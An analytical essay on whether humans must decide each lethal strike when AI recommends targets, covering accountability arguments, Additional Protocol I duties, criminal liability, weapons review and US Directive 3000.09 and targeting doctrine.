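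Filler's reply draws on the military's own argument for the principle, which concerns the chain of command. A state authorizes particular people to use force, and they must answer for how they use it. Under US Navy Regulations a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep, and the Navy relieves a captain after a negligent collision that happened while someone else was on the bridge. A machine can carry out orders but cannot take the captain's place, because removing a machine from service does not hold anyone to account. An article in The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, similarly argues that an Australian commander fighting beside allies still answers to Australian law and the Australian people, so an ally's targeting standard cannot replace Australia's own.

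The example of the sleeping captain does not fully answer Sparrow's worry about fairness. Filler explains that the Navy removes leaders who fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, and a captain has some control over that. An officer who releases a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict may not have had a comparable chance to make it safe. But in that case the officer was wrong to release it, and Filler also accepts that people must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they mean to use it. An officer can therefore be answerable for the decision to deploy a system, provided that the officer had good grounds for expecting what it would do. Champagne and Tonkens drop that condition, and their proposal assigns blame to someone without giving that person any control. Criminal liability is a narrower question with its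 own tests.

A decision-support system should not create a responsibility gap, because a person approves each strike. Sparrow agrees that human approval avoids the problem for now but doubts that it will last, because the pressures that lead armies to buy these systems will also make the human approver look slow.

The approver can also keep the job of approving targets but lose most of the control over the decision. The article in The Cove describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on an AI system's recommendations and must answer for them, even though the commander did not help produce or check them and cannot fully audit them. Filler worries that commanders could become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" while senior leaders plead ignorance and their subordinates take the blame. Blaming someone for a mistake is fair only if that person could have prevented it.

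### Dignity and the encyclical

Asaro is concerned with what people owe the victim before the attack. Human beings have a right to life, and others may override it only under limited conditions. Asaro argues that one of these conditions is a considered and informed decision by a human being, and that an automated process cannot give a life this kind of consideration. So states and combatants have a duty not to let such a process start lethal force unless a human has judged its legitimacy "in each and every case". Asaro therefore holds the strict version of the principle, whereas Filler's commander may approve a whole category of targets.

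Others put the point in terms of dignity. In Filler's summary, it is tragic when a person kills someone, but an algorithm that processes and terminates a human being reduces them to a data point. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) lists Asaro among those who object to autonomous weapons for this reason, and Birnbacher and Pop among the critics who think dignity is a poor basis for the objection.

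A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that the indignity matters less than the lives saved if the algorithm kills fewer people. The objection is also hard to limit to algorithms. A gun crew that shells a ridge knows nothing about the individuals on it and doesn't consider each life. If that is acceptable because an officer considered the place and time, then an officer who picks the place and time for an autonomous weapon may also have done enough.

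Some defenders extend the objection to killing without AI rather than drop it. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines already show disrespect for human life, because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that there are moral limits on how far anyone should systematise violence, and they cite colonial warfare and genocide as systematic killing that predates AI. On this view, a human staff working through a long list of targets may be open to the same objection as a machine.

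Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a letter of Catholic teaching, combines concerns about dignity and responsibility. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), both Leo and his predecessor Francis have argued that surrendering lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and insulates leaders from the moral weight of their actions. Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Leo also asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from the designers to those who "rely on them for concrete decisions". This wording covers people who act on a machine's advice as well as those who release autonomous weapons.

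The Vatican distinguishes between a choice and a decision. According to Word on Fire, a Catholic outlet, a machine can make a choice by picking between options using predefined criteria, but a decision is a human act that involves ethical reflection and a sense of responsibility towards the people affected. An officer who accepts every target with a confidence score above 0.9 is applying a predefined criterion, and so has made a choice but not a decision in the Vatican's sense.

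### When refusing the machine costs lives

Leaving the decision to a human can do harm. Filler considers a commander who knowingly uses a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and rigorously constrained AI system is available. This commander accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety" and may have what philosophers call dirty hands, the guilt leaders incur when every available option does some wrong.

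Suppose a human staff misidentifies 6 of every 100 targets and the software misidentifies 2. Over 500 strikes, a military that refuses the software would hit 30 wrong targets instead of 10. Having a person make the mistakes does not reduce the harm to the people in the 20 additional buildings.

Still, these numbers are a reason to let software identify targets, which even the strict principle allows. The commander can use the better identifications and go on deciding about each attack. Murray wanted software to identify targets and soldiers to decide whether to fire. He put the accuracy of the Army's experimental algorithms at about 98.8 per cent, while Cold War tank gunners counted as battle-ready if they told friend from foe correctly 80 per cent of the time. The principle leads to more deaths only where the human decision makes the result worse, because it takes too long or because people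 overrule correct identifications. A delay can kill the defenders when rockets are incoming, but an extra hour usually does little harm when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow.

Filler's dilemma also depends on what the commander knows. Filler describes the AI option as more precise but "less proven", and a commander can't rely on the figure of 2 in 100 if it comes from tests in different terrain. Filler allows that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. So a commander who refuses the machine is blameworthy only if there was good evidence that it would do better in that setting.

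In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, retired general Deptula argues that autonomous weapons with suitable controls and experienced operators can make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive. If he is right, the case for a human decision on every target is weaker, but someone still has to decide where and when to use such a weapon.

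### Telling the two apart

Filler cites the political theorist Toni Erskine for the view that a commander abdicates by treating a machine's output as an authoritative determination instead of an input to their own judgment. The difference depends partly on what the commander was thinking, which nobody else can observe, so it is easier to ask whether the commander would have refused the proposal if it had been wrong and the available evidence had shown it. If so, the commander delegated the search but made the decision. If they would have approved it anyway, they left the decision to the machine.

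To pass this test, a person needs some evidence besides the recommendation itself, and time to examine that evidence. Filler also expects commanders to know when and why a system is reliable, and thinks those who can't explain this have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

Ramos passes the test despite the outcome, because Ramos would presumably have held fire if the snipers or the machine-gun team, who did the observing, had reported friendly troops at that spot. Conversely, a commander can abdicate every decision for a month and still hit only lawful targets if the software happens to be right.

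Suppose a commander has approved all 400 targets that a system proposed. This record is evidence of abdication but not proof, since the system may be very good or the staff may have removed the bad proposals beforehand. If 1 proposal in 20 contained an error that a careful look would reveal, and errors were independent, the chance that all 400 were free of such errors would be about one in 800 million. If only 1 in 200 did, the chance would be about 13 per cent. Careful review would plausibly produce a perfect approval rate only if such errors were rare, and the commander should be able to show that they are.

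The test applies to single cases. If the commander would still have approved one of the warehouses had its photographs shown a working bakery and the system's recommendation been the same, they abdicated that decision, and probably the other 399 too.

Several critics warn that human approval can become a formality. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns of judgment that becomes "procedural rather than reflective". Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, find that human oversight is often only nominal, and blame incentives, opaque systems and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on governments to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated"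 and to keep speed and scale within what users can mentally handle.

The commander did make a decision by choosing to rely on the system after studying its test results, and should answer for it. But that was one decision to adopt a policy, like switching an air-defence gun to automatic, and it satisfies only the looser version of the principle. The paperwork shows 400 human approvals. When a gun is on automatic, everyone knows that nobody will check each target, so they can keep friendly aircraft away. Senior officers who see 400 signatures will assume that someone checked, so they have no reason to impose the limits they would put on an openly automatic system.

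## What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict requires somebody to verify each target, weigh the harm to civilians and call off the attack if the facts change. It has no express rule that a person must approve each target, so a commander who signs 400 proposals unread has not broken a rule about signatures, but signing them does not replace any of the required work.

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is the fullest written version of these duties. Its Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These must be people, since a program cannot owe a legal duty, but the article doesn't require a person to look at every target. An officer who switches an air-defence gun to automatic has also decided upon its attacks, and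 can meet the duties beforehand by limiting when, where and at what the gun may fire.

The legal case for human confirmation is therefore indirect. If nobody can meet the duties in advance, a person has to meet them for each target. This is nearly always necessary for a building in a town, because its status depends on who is using it at the time.

### Verifying, weighing and cancelling

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. States generally read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account, so an attacker with better means of checking must do more. Watching for another half-hour is feasible when a drone is overhead and the target will not move, but it may not be when rockets are being launched from the roof. If doubt remains about whether a building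 that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The attacker must also presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, sets no fixed ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) quotes Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others, so nobody can set a tolerable number for a whole category of target. Software can use a preset limit to send difficult cases to a senior officer, but a strike that stays under the limit may still be unlawful.

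Planners must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. If software ranks targets by military value alone, an officer who takes the top five could break this rule without noticing. However, the United States does not accept the rule as binding on countries outside the treaty.

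The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. It applies to anyone able to stop the attack, including the crew. Someone who is not looking will not notice these facts, but the same article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Approving a building on Monday and not looking at it again before Thursday's strike is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

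### Countries outside the treaty

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but customary law still binds both. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it covers most of what an approver has to do.

| Duty | Articles of the Protocol | Binding on countries outside it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives, take feasible steps to verify them, avoid excessive civilian harm, cancel when the facts change | 51, 52, 57 | Yes, as custom |
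| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | 50, 52 | Disputed |
| Prevent and punish war crimes by subordinates | 86, 87 | Yes, as custom |
| Review new weapons for legality | 36 | Disputed |

The Pentagon has changed its position on the presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries, documents the change. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption, and argued that fighters might exploit one and so put civilians at greater risk. Under the 2023 wording, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

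This is weaker than the Protocol's rule, which keeps a house protected when there is doubt. The manual lets information pointing the other way remove that protection, and it does not specify how much information that takes. An officer might conclude that one alert from a program is enough. Another Lieber Institute commentary argues that an attack may sometimes go ahead despite some doubt, but only if the attacker acts in good faith, considers the available information and takes feasible steps to verify the target. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found the changes legally significant but confusing to implement. The Pentagon stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

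### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, whatever the result. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace this idea to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. Rendulic's troops had devastated northern Norway as they retreated in 1944, expecting a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on this charge because the destruction had seemed necessary given the facts as they appeared at the time.

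The approver's belief must also be reasonable. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged proportionality by what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, if that person made reasonable use of the available information. An officer who never opened the page showing a school next to the target cannot rely on an honest belief that there was no school.

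Software such as Maven increases the information that counts as available. A commander who can easily open the drone video and the no-strike list has a harder time pleading ignorance. Trabucco and Larsen expect advanced systems to raise the demand for certainty, which could make some commanders too cautious and lead others to trust the software too much. They also warn that the volume of recommendations could overwhelm the people reviewing them. A court would then have to decide whether information counts as available if it was on the system but nobody had time to read it.

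### A command post at 94 per cent

Suppose a system reports with 94 per cent confidence that a building is an enemy command post. Assume, generously, that the score is well calibrated, so that 94 of every 100 buildings given that score are command posts. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) examines three decisions under international humanitarian law (IHL, also called the law of armed conflict) that depend on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions would work. The score bears directly only on the first decision, and does not settle it.

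A commander who approved 50 buildings on such scores alone should expect about three of them not to be command posts. Whether the remaining doubt is acceptable for a single building depends on what else the commander could check. Suppose a drone would spot couriers or aerials at 80 per cent of real command posts and at 10 per cent of other buildings, and that this evidence is independent of whatever produced the score. The odds that the building is a command post start at 94 to 6. If the drone spots something, the odds rise eightfold, to a probability of about 99 per cent. If it spots nothing, they fall to two-ninths, a probability of about 78 per cent. A commander who has the drone and the time but doesn't use them has not done everything feasible, however high the first score was.

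The label also doesn't include the number of civilians inside or next door. If an attack would kill four civilians at a real command post but 40 if the building is a block of flats, the expected toll is 0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 40, or about six deaths. The small chance of a mistake raises the estimate by more than half. The treaty does not specify whether a commander should include this chance when judging proportionality, but leaving it out understates the expected harm. The toll may also depend on the weapon and the hour, so the commander needs to know when people are at home.

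The score also does not measure the military advantage of a strike. The label "command post" can apply to a headquarters directing an offensive or to a reserve site with one radio operator. If the staff could resume work elsewhere within an hour, destroying the building may achieve very little, so even modest civilian harm could be excessive.

Finally, the score applies to the building as the sensors last recorded it. If the images are five days old and there is a one-in-ten chance each day that the staff have moved out for good, the probability that the building is still a command post is 0.94 × 0.9⁵, or about 56 per cent. The screen will still show 94 unless someone has programmed the score to fall as the images age.

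### Relying on a system that tested well

Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check themselves. Defenders of relying on software can argue that a program with a low measured error rate deserves at least as much trust as a tired analyst whose error rate nobody has measured. Trabucco and Larsen see some merit in the view that such systems are not fundamentally new, because they supply information and people still decide.

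But they also point out that a program can frame the military problem and the possible solutions for its users, who may be unable to tell how it reached a recommendation or whether it worked as intended. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) doubt the tests themselves, because they consider it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, particularly one where civilians come and go.

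A system's good average performance in tests cannot on its own satisfy Article 57, which requires doing everything feasible to verify the target of each attack. A test run last year did not check the particular building about to be attacked. Test results matter most when there is no time for further checks. Relying on the system may then be reasonable if the tests resembled present conditions and the commander knows that they did. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard.

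Reliance that was reasonable at first can also become unreasonable. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability. Suppose 5 per cent of the targets a system suggested in tests were wrong, but assessments of its first 40 strikes find eight wrong targets. If the tested rate still held and errors were independent, the chance of eight or more would be less than one in a thousand. A commander who receives those assessments can no longer rely on the tests. If staff do not look for mistakes, however, the commander may never learn that the system is less reliable than the tests suggested.

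### Proving a crime

If the building at 94 per cent was a shelter and the families in it died, the officer who approved the strike may have broken the duty to verify, but that is not automatically a crime. The Protocol classes an attack on civilians as a grave breach, and so a war crime, only if someone commits it "wilfully". The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The officer meant to destroy the building but believed it was a command post, and a genuine mistake of this kind normally defeats the charge.

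The law is less clear if the officer knew that the program often mistook shelters for command posts and approved the strike anyway. The judges in the Galić case read "wilfully" to include recklessness but not negligence, but Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that many international crimes require more than recklessness. Proof is also difficult, because an opaque program may leave no usable record of its reasoning, and a later update may prevent investigators from reconstructing what it did. Scharf and Bazzy also warn that liability based on fault can give people a reason not to learn how their systems fail. An officer who has read the test report can better judge when it is reasonable to rely on the system, but is also easier to convict after ignoring the report's warnings.

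Command responsibility covers the officer's superiors. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, and to report and punish any that occur. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude there was one, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. If a colonel's logs show officers approving each target in ten seconds without opening the video, the colonel has information suggesting that nobody is verifying targets, and cannot safely wait for proof that a particular strike was unlawful.

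Scharf and Bazzy want courts to extend command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to ensure that the system is properly designed and tested, monitor it, and intervene when it goes wrong. Programmers and procurement officers would also be responsible, and only people would be punished. The proposal fits the existing doctrine poorly. Command responsibility requires that a subordinate broke the law, which software cannot do, and that a superior had the power to prevent or punish the breach. A programmer at a company rarely has that power over a military operation. The proposal may also be unnecessary for decision-support systems, since the officer who approves the strike is already a human subordinate.

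Scharf and Bazzy also draw on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had knowingly contributed to the group that committed the crimes, and they would hold commanders liable on similar grounds for deploying a system with known risks. But Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes. If an officer follows a wrong recommendation in good faith, there may be no crime for anyone to be an accessory to.

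Some scholars favour strict liability, which would avoid these difficulties because it requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject it because international criminal law has traditionally required a guilty mind. Strict liability would also treat an officer who spent an hour checking the building the same as one who checked nothing. The state's responsibility is easier to establish. Under Article 91, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations, so the families' claim need not depend on convicting the officer.

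### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States have not agreed whether a program that recommends targets falls under the article.

Trabucco and Larsen discuss the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's proposal that a system should undergo review if it meets four criteria: it could challenge the state's compliance with the law, is integral to military decisions, provides information people can act on rather than merely displaying data, and is intended and able to contribute to harm, directly or indirectly. A weather display would probably fail at least one of these criteria. Maven seems to meet all four when staff use it to choose targets and match them with weapons.

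Trabucco and Larsen reply that procurement already includes extensive testing and could include a legal review designed for software. That might be enough, but ordinary acceptance tests mostly check whether a program does what the buyer ordered. If the buyer ordered a ranking by military value, the program could pass every test even if the ranking took no account of the civilians who live near each target.

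Scholars also disagree about countries outside the Protocol. Scharf and Bazzy conclude that Israel has no obligation to conduct these reviews, whereas Assaad and Dorsey say the duty is arguably part of customary law. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol, and that a Pentagon directive now requires it. The purpose of the US review is to determine whether a weapon could be used lawfully, so in the United States, too, someone must first decide whether decision-support software counts as a weapon.

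Even a thorough review can go out of date. Wood and Hamilton note that armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent data from the war, but small changes to the data can alter its behaviour considerably. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that a single review before deployment is no longer enough, and that a change of use may require a new one. They give the example of Maven, a video-analysis tool that its operators later used for targeting.

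It would make more sense to require a full review only when an update could change which targets the program recommends or how often it is wrong, since reviewing every update in full would delay corrections that might save lives. Retraining a model for a different city would require a review, while changing the map's colours normally would not. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. But the companies would decide whether to follow the advice, and someone would still have to test each new version.

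Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems used in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal review, because the problems lay more in how forces used them. A review of the software cannot establish whether anyone checked a particular building, so the officer who approves the strike must do so. The officer must also know when the software has changed, because a score of 94 per cent may carry a different error rate in the new version than in the old one.

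## Human judgment in US directives and targeting doctrine

The law of armed conflict largely leaves each state to decide who must review a target and when. The United States has set out most of its decisions in Pentagon documents. Some of these are orders, while others are guidance that a commander may depart from.

### Orders and guidance

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version, and in June 2026 the president ordered another rewrite. The 2023 text is an order to every service, command and agency in the department, and it gives field commanders no general power to set it aside in unusual situations.

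Doctrine describes how forces should normally do a job. In the preface to their 2018 targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call its guidance "authoritative" and tell commanders to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Doctrine still has a lot of influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *JP 3-60 Joint Targeting and U.S. Targeted Killings* explains that planners refer to it in their war plans and identify any deviations from it. A commander who skips the validation board in an emergency may have to explain why, but has not disobeyed the manual.

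Advice in the U.S. Air Force's targeting doctrine can also later become binding on a squadron's intelligence staff. *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), a 17-page Air Force instruction, is consistent with that doctrine, and its first page states that compliance is mandatory.

### What the directive asks of people

The best-known rule in Directive 3000.09 is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both versions of the directive contain these words, but neither defines "appropriate". Other paragraphs require training in this judgment and require the people who authorise or operate the weapons to use "appropriate care", but no paragraph requires a person to approve each target.

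The omission was deliberate, according to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. Horowitz takes appropriate judgment to mean that an informed and accountable person decides to use force before the weapon does so. That decision can come well before the weapon finds its target, as these examples show:

- The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when more missiles are coming in than a person can track.
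- A future air-to-air missile might search for its target with a vision algorithm in an area where the enemy jams all radio links. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, but nobody can call it back.
- A future drone aircraft might have permission to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The commander who approved the mission would be responsible for every bomber it shot at.

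Horowitz considers an autonomous tank a harder case because it would encounter a much greater variety of situations and targets. It would probably need closer human oversight and a narrower mission.

These examples fit the looser version of the principle that people must decide. If a commander's approval of a mission is enough, it is hard to think of a weapon that the word "judgment" alone would rule out. The accompanying rules are stricter. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited only the time, and the 2023 version added the area. Developers must test the weapon against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and the controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. These rules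 make an early decision informed, because a commander can judge in advance only what a weapon will do within known limits.

The Pentagon has a stricter requirement for human involvement with nuclear weapons than with other weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Horowitz, the United States commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. For other weapons, the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it suggests more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

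Admiral Cooper's promise about final decisions therefore went further than the directive. Horowitz notes that senior leaders sometimes cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. A commander can create one by order, but a successor could withdraw the order.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that can select targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

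The 2023 glossary defines a specific group as particular targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a model of tank. An officer who picks out six radars in a photograph is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar in a valley is using an autonomous weapon, even though that officer approved the launch and the class of target.

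The directive allows the software in semi-autonomous weapons to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over selection. It defines selection as identifying a target for engagement. It sets no minimum time and does not list the evidence the operator must see, so an operator who clicks "accept" on 200 labelled boxes in a row has arguably selected 200 targets.

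The classification depends on how people intend to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile, fired into a crowded area with no particular target in mind, would be working as an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon in this way without the approval it would need as an autonomous one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

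The 2012 version explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost their radio link, they would not select and attack a target that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule, but a drone designed to pick a new target after losing contact would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon and need approval from senior officials, as it would have under the 2012 version.

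### Senior review and its exemptions

Most kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before formal development begins. They need approval again before entering service, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. At both stages the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. At the second stage, they also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls.

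The officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use. If developers substantially change its algorithms, its mission, its targets or the setting where it will operate, it needs a new review. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

| Kind of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the target | Not required |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending bases, ships or crewed vehicles against objects in sudden or massed attacks | Not required |
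| Autonomous but supervised, defending deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against objects | Not required |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as some jamming) against objects | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one meant to attack people | Required |

The last row shows how little the directive forbids. Officials may approve an autonomous weapon that attacks people, although Horowitz thinks it would be much harder to show that such a weapon works than to show the same for one that attacks ships or planes. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version drops that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

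It is unclear how often the review has stopped or changed anything. According to a 2019 report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the reviews were secret, or developers had avoided them by keeping an operator in charge of target selection, in which case the directive would have had an effect without any reviews.

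The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart of the decisions and a working group to help officials through them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision turned a vague process into a clear procedure but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### Software that only recommends

The 2023 directive's exclusions include mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last of these was not among the exclusions in the 2012 directive. Maven recommends targets and weapons and lets a user order a strike, but it does not itself carry or guide a weapon. Software of this kind therefore largely falls outside the directive, even when it has ranked every target on the commander's list.

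This puts the boundary in an odd place. Suppose a developer installs the same detection model in an armed drone and in a program at a command post. The copy in the drone points out targets to an operator, so it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review, but the directive requires realistic testing, clear controls, operator training, and monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. None of these rules covers the copy at the command post, although that copy may influence hundreds of strikes by many weapons.

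Directive 3000.09 does not cover programs that draft plans, because they are not weapons, even though a bad plan could lead artillery to the wrong place. The Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade therefore did not have to satisfy the directive before trying a large language model called CamoGPT. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the brigade tested the model on a classified network and compared its proposed courses of action with those of human planners. The model quickly produced a framework, and the planners added context and creative problem-solving.

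Pentagon officials could reply that other policies fill the gap. Horowitz told reporters that cyber capabilities were left out because several other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Decision-support systems are subject to the law of war and to the ethical principles for AI that the defence secretary adopted in 2020. The principles call for auditable methods and data sources, and for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI.

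But the principles do not specify who must check a targeting program, against what standard, or by when. Neither does the law, and CNN reports that it places no explicit limits on where commanders may use AI in the targeting process. Lawmakers evidently see a gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change".

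If engineers connected a targeting program to a gun so that a high score triggered a shot, the combination would select and engage targets without an operator. On a natural reading, that would make it an autonomous weapon system covered by the directive. The directive places almost no limits on automating the earlier steps of searching, scoring, ranking and drafting.

### The 2018 manual and its successor

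For an officer who works with AI recommendations, targeting doctrine therefore matters more than the directive. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 manual makes human approval part of the targeting procedure, although the commander can delegate both validating targets and approving the prioritised list.

An earlier edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes the same assumption. It calls targeting a command function that requires the commander's involvement and is "not mechanical". It warns that staff who lose sight of the commander's objectives end up merely matching available weapons to targets. If the enemy cuts communications, it says, airmen at lower levels should make decisions themselves, guided by what they know of the commander's intent. Horowitz's jammed missile handles the same loss of communications differently, by having software search for a target.

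An Army manual also keeps the decision with commanders, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. The article says that in current practice, analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide, while the software only sorts and ranks. Doctrine can establish who is supposed to act at each step, but it cannot show how carefully they do it.

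In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of the joint manual without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them on 25 June. The new edition describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a step beyond today's human-in-the-loop systems, and this phrase attracted the most attention.

*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, states that the rules now in force rely on a human operator to initiate each action. The new edition of the manual anticipates systems in which AI could start certain steps of the process under a person's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the AI tools in use do not select and strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the statement is not evidence of what the manual would allow.

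Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, also describes a possible transition and a current rule that humans initiate actions. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. A Russian state outlet has an interest in making US plans sound alarming, so this claim deserves some caution. Even so, the claim is about what may become necessary later, and none of these accounts describes AI being allowed to start an attack now.

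"Initiates actions" could also cover very different things. A program might detect a possible rocket launcher and turn a second drone's camera towards it without human approval. It might open a target folder and send it to the validation board, or reserve an aircraft for a strike that an officer has yet to approve. In each case, a person could still decide on the attack. If the program ordered the attack itself and left the officer to stop it, no person would have confirmed the target.

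The new edition also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and concedes that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, according to passages quoted in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's site. Wondrasek objects that the manual offers no ethical guidelines for resolving these dilemmas.

### Public traces of the new edition

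The Air Force has published some indirect evidence. It released a new edition of its own targeting manual on 1 May 2026, within weeks of the joint edition's approval. The Air Force newsletter *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) says the new manual incorporates updates from the joint one, including 50 revised definitions. The new manual also adds requirements on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission.

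The newsletter's paragraph on targeting does not mention AI. Its summary of another manual released the same day, on countering weapons of mass destruction, does mention AI, so the newsletter does not seem to avoid the subject. The omission suggests that much of the joint revision concerns ordinary procedure and that the passage on AI is a small part of it. The evidence is weak, since a one-paragraph summary of a whole manual could easily leave out one forward-looking passage.

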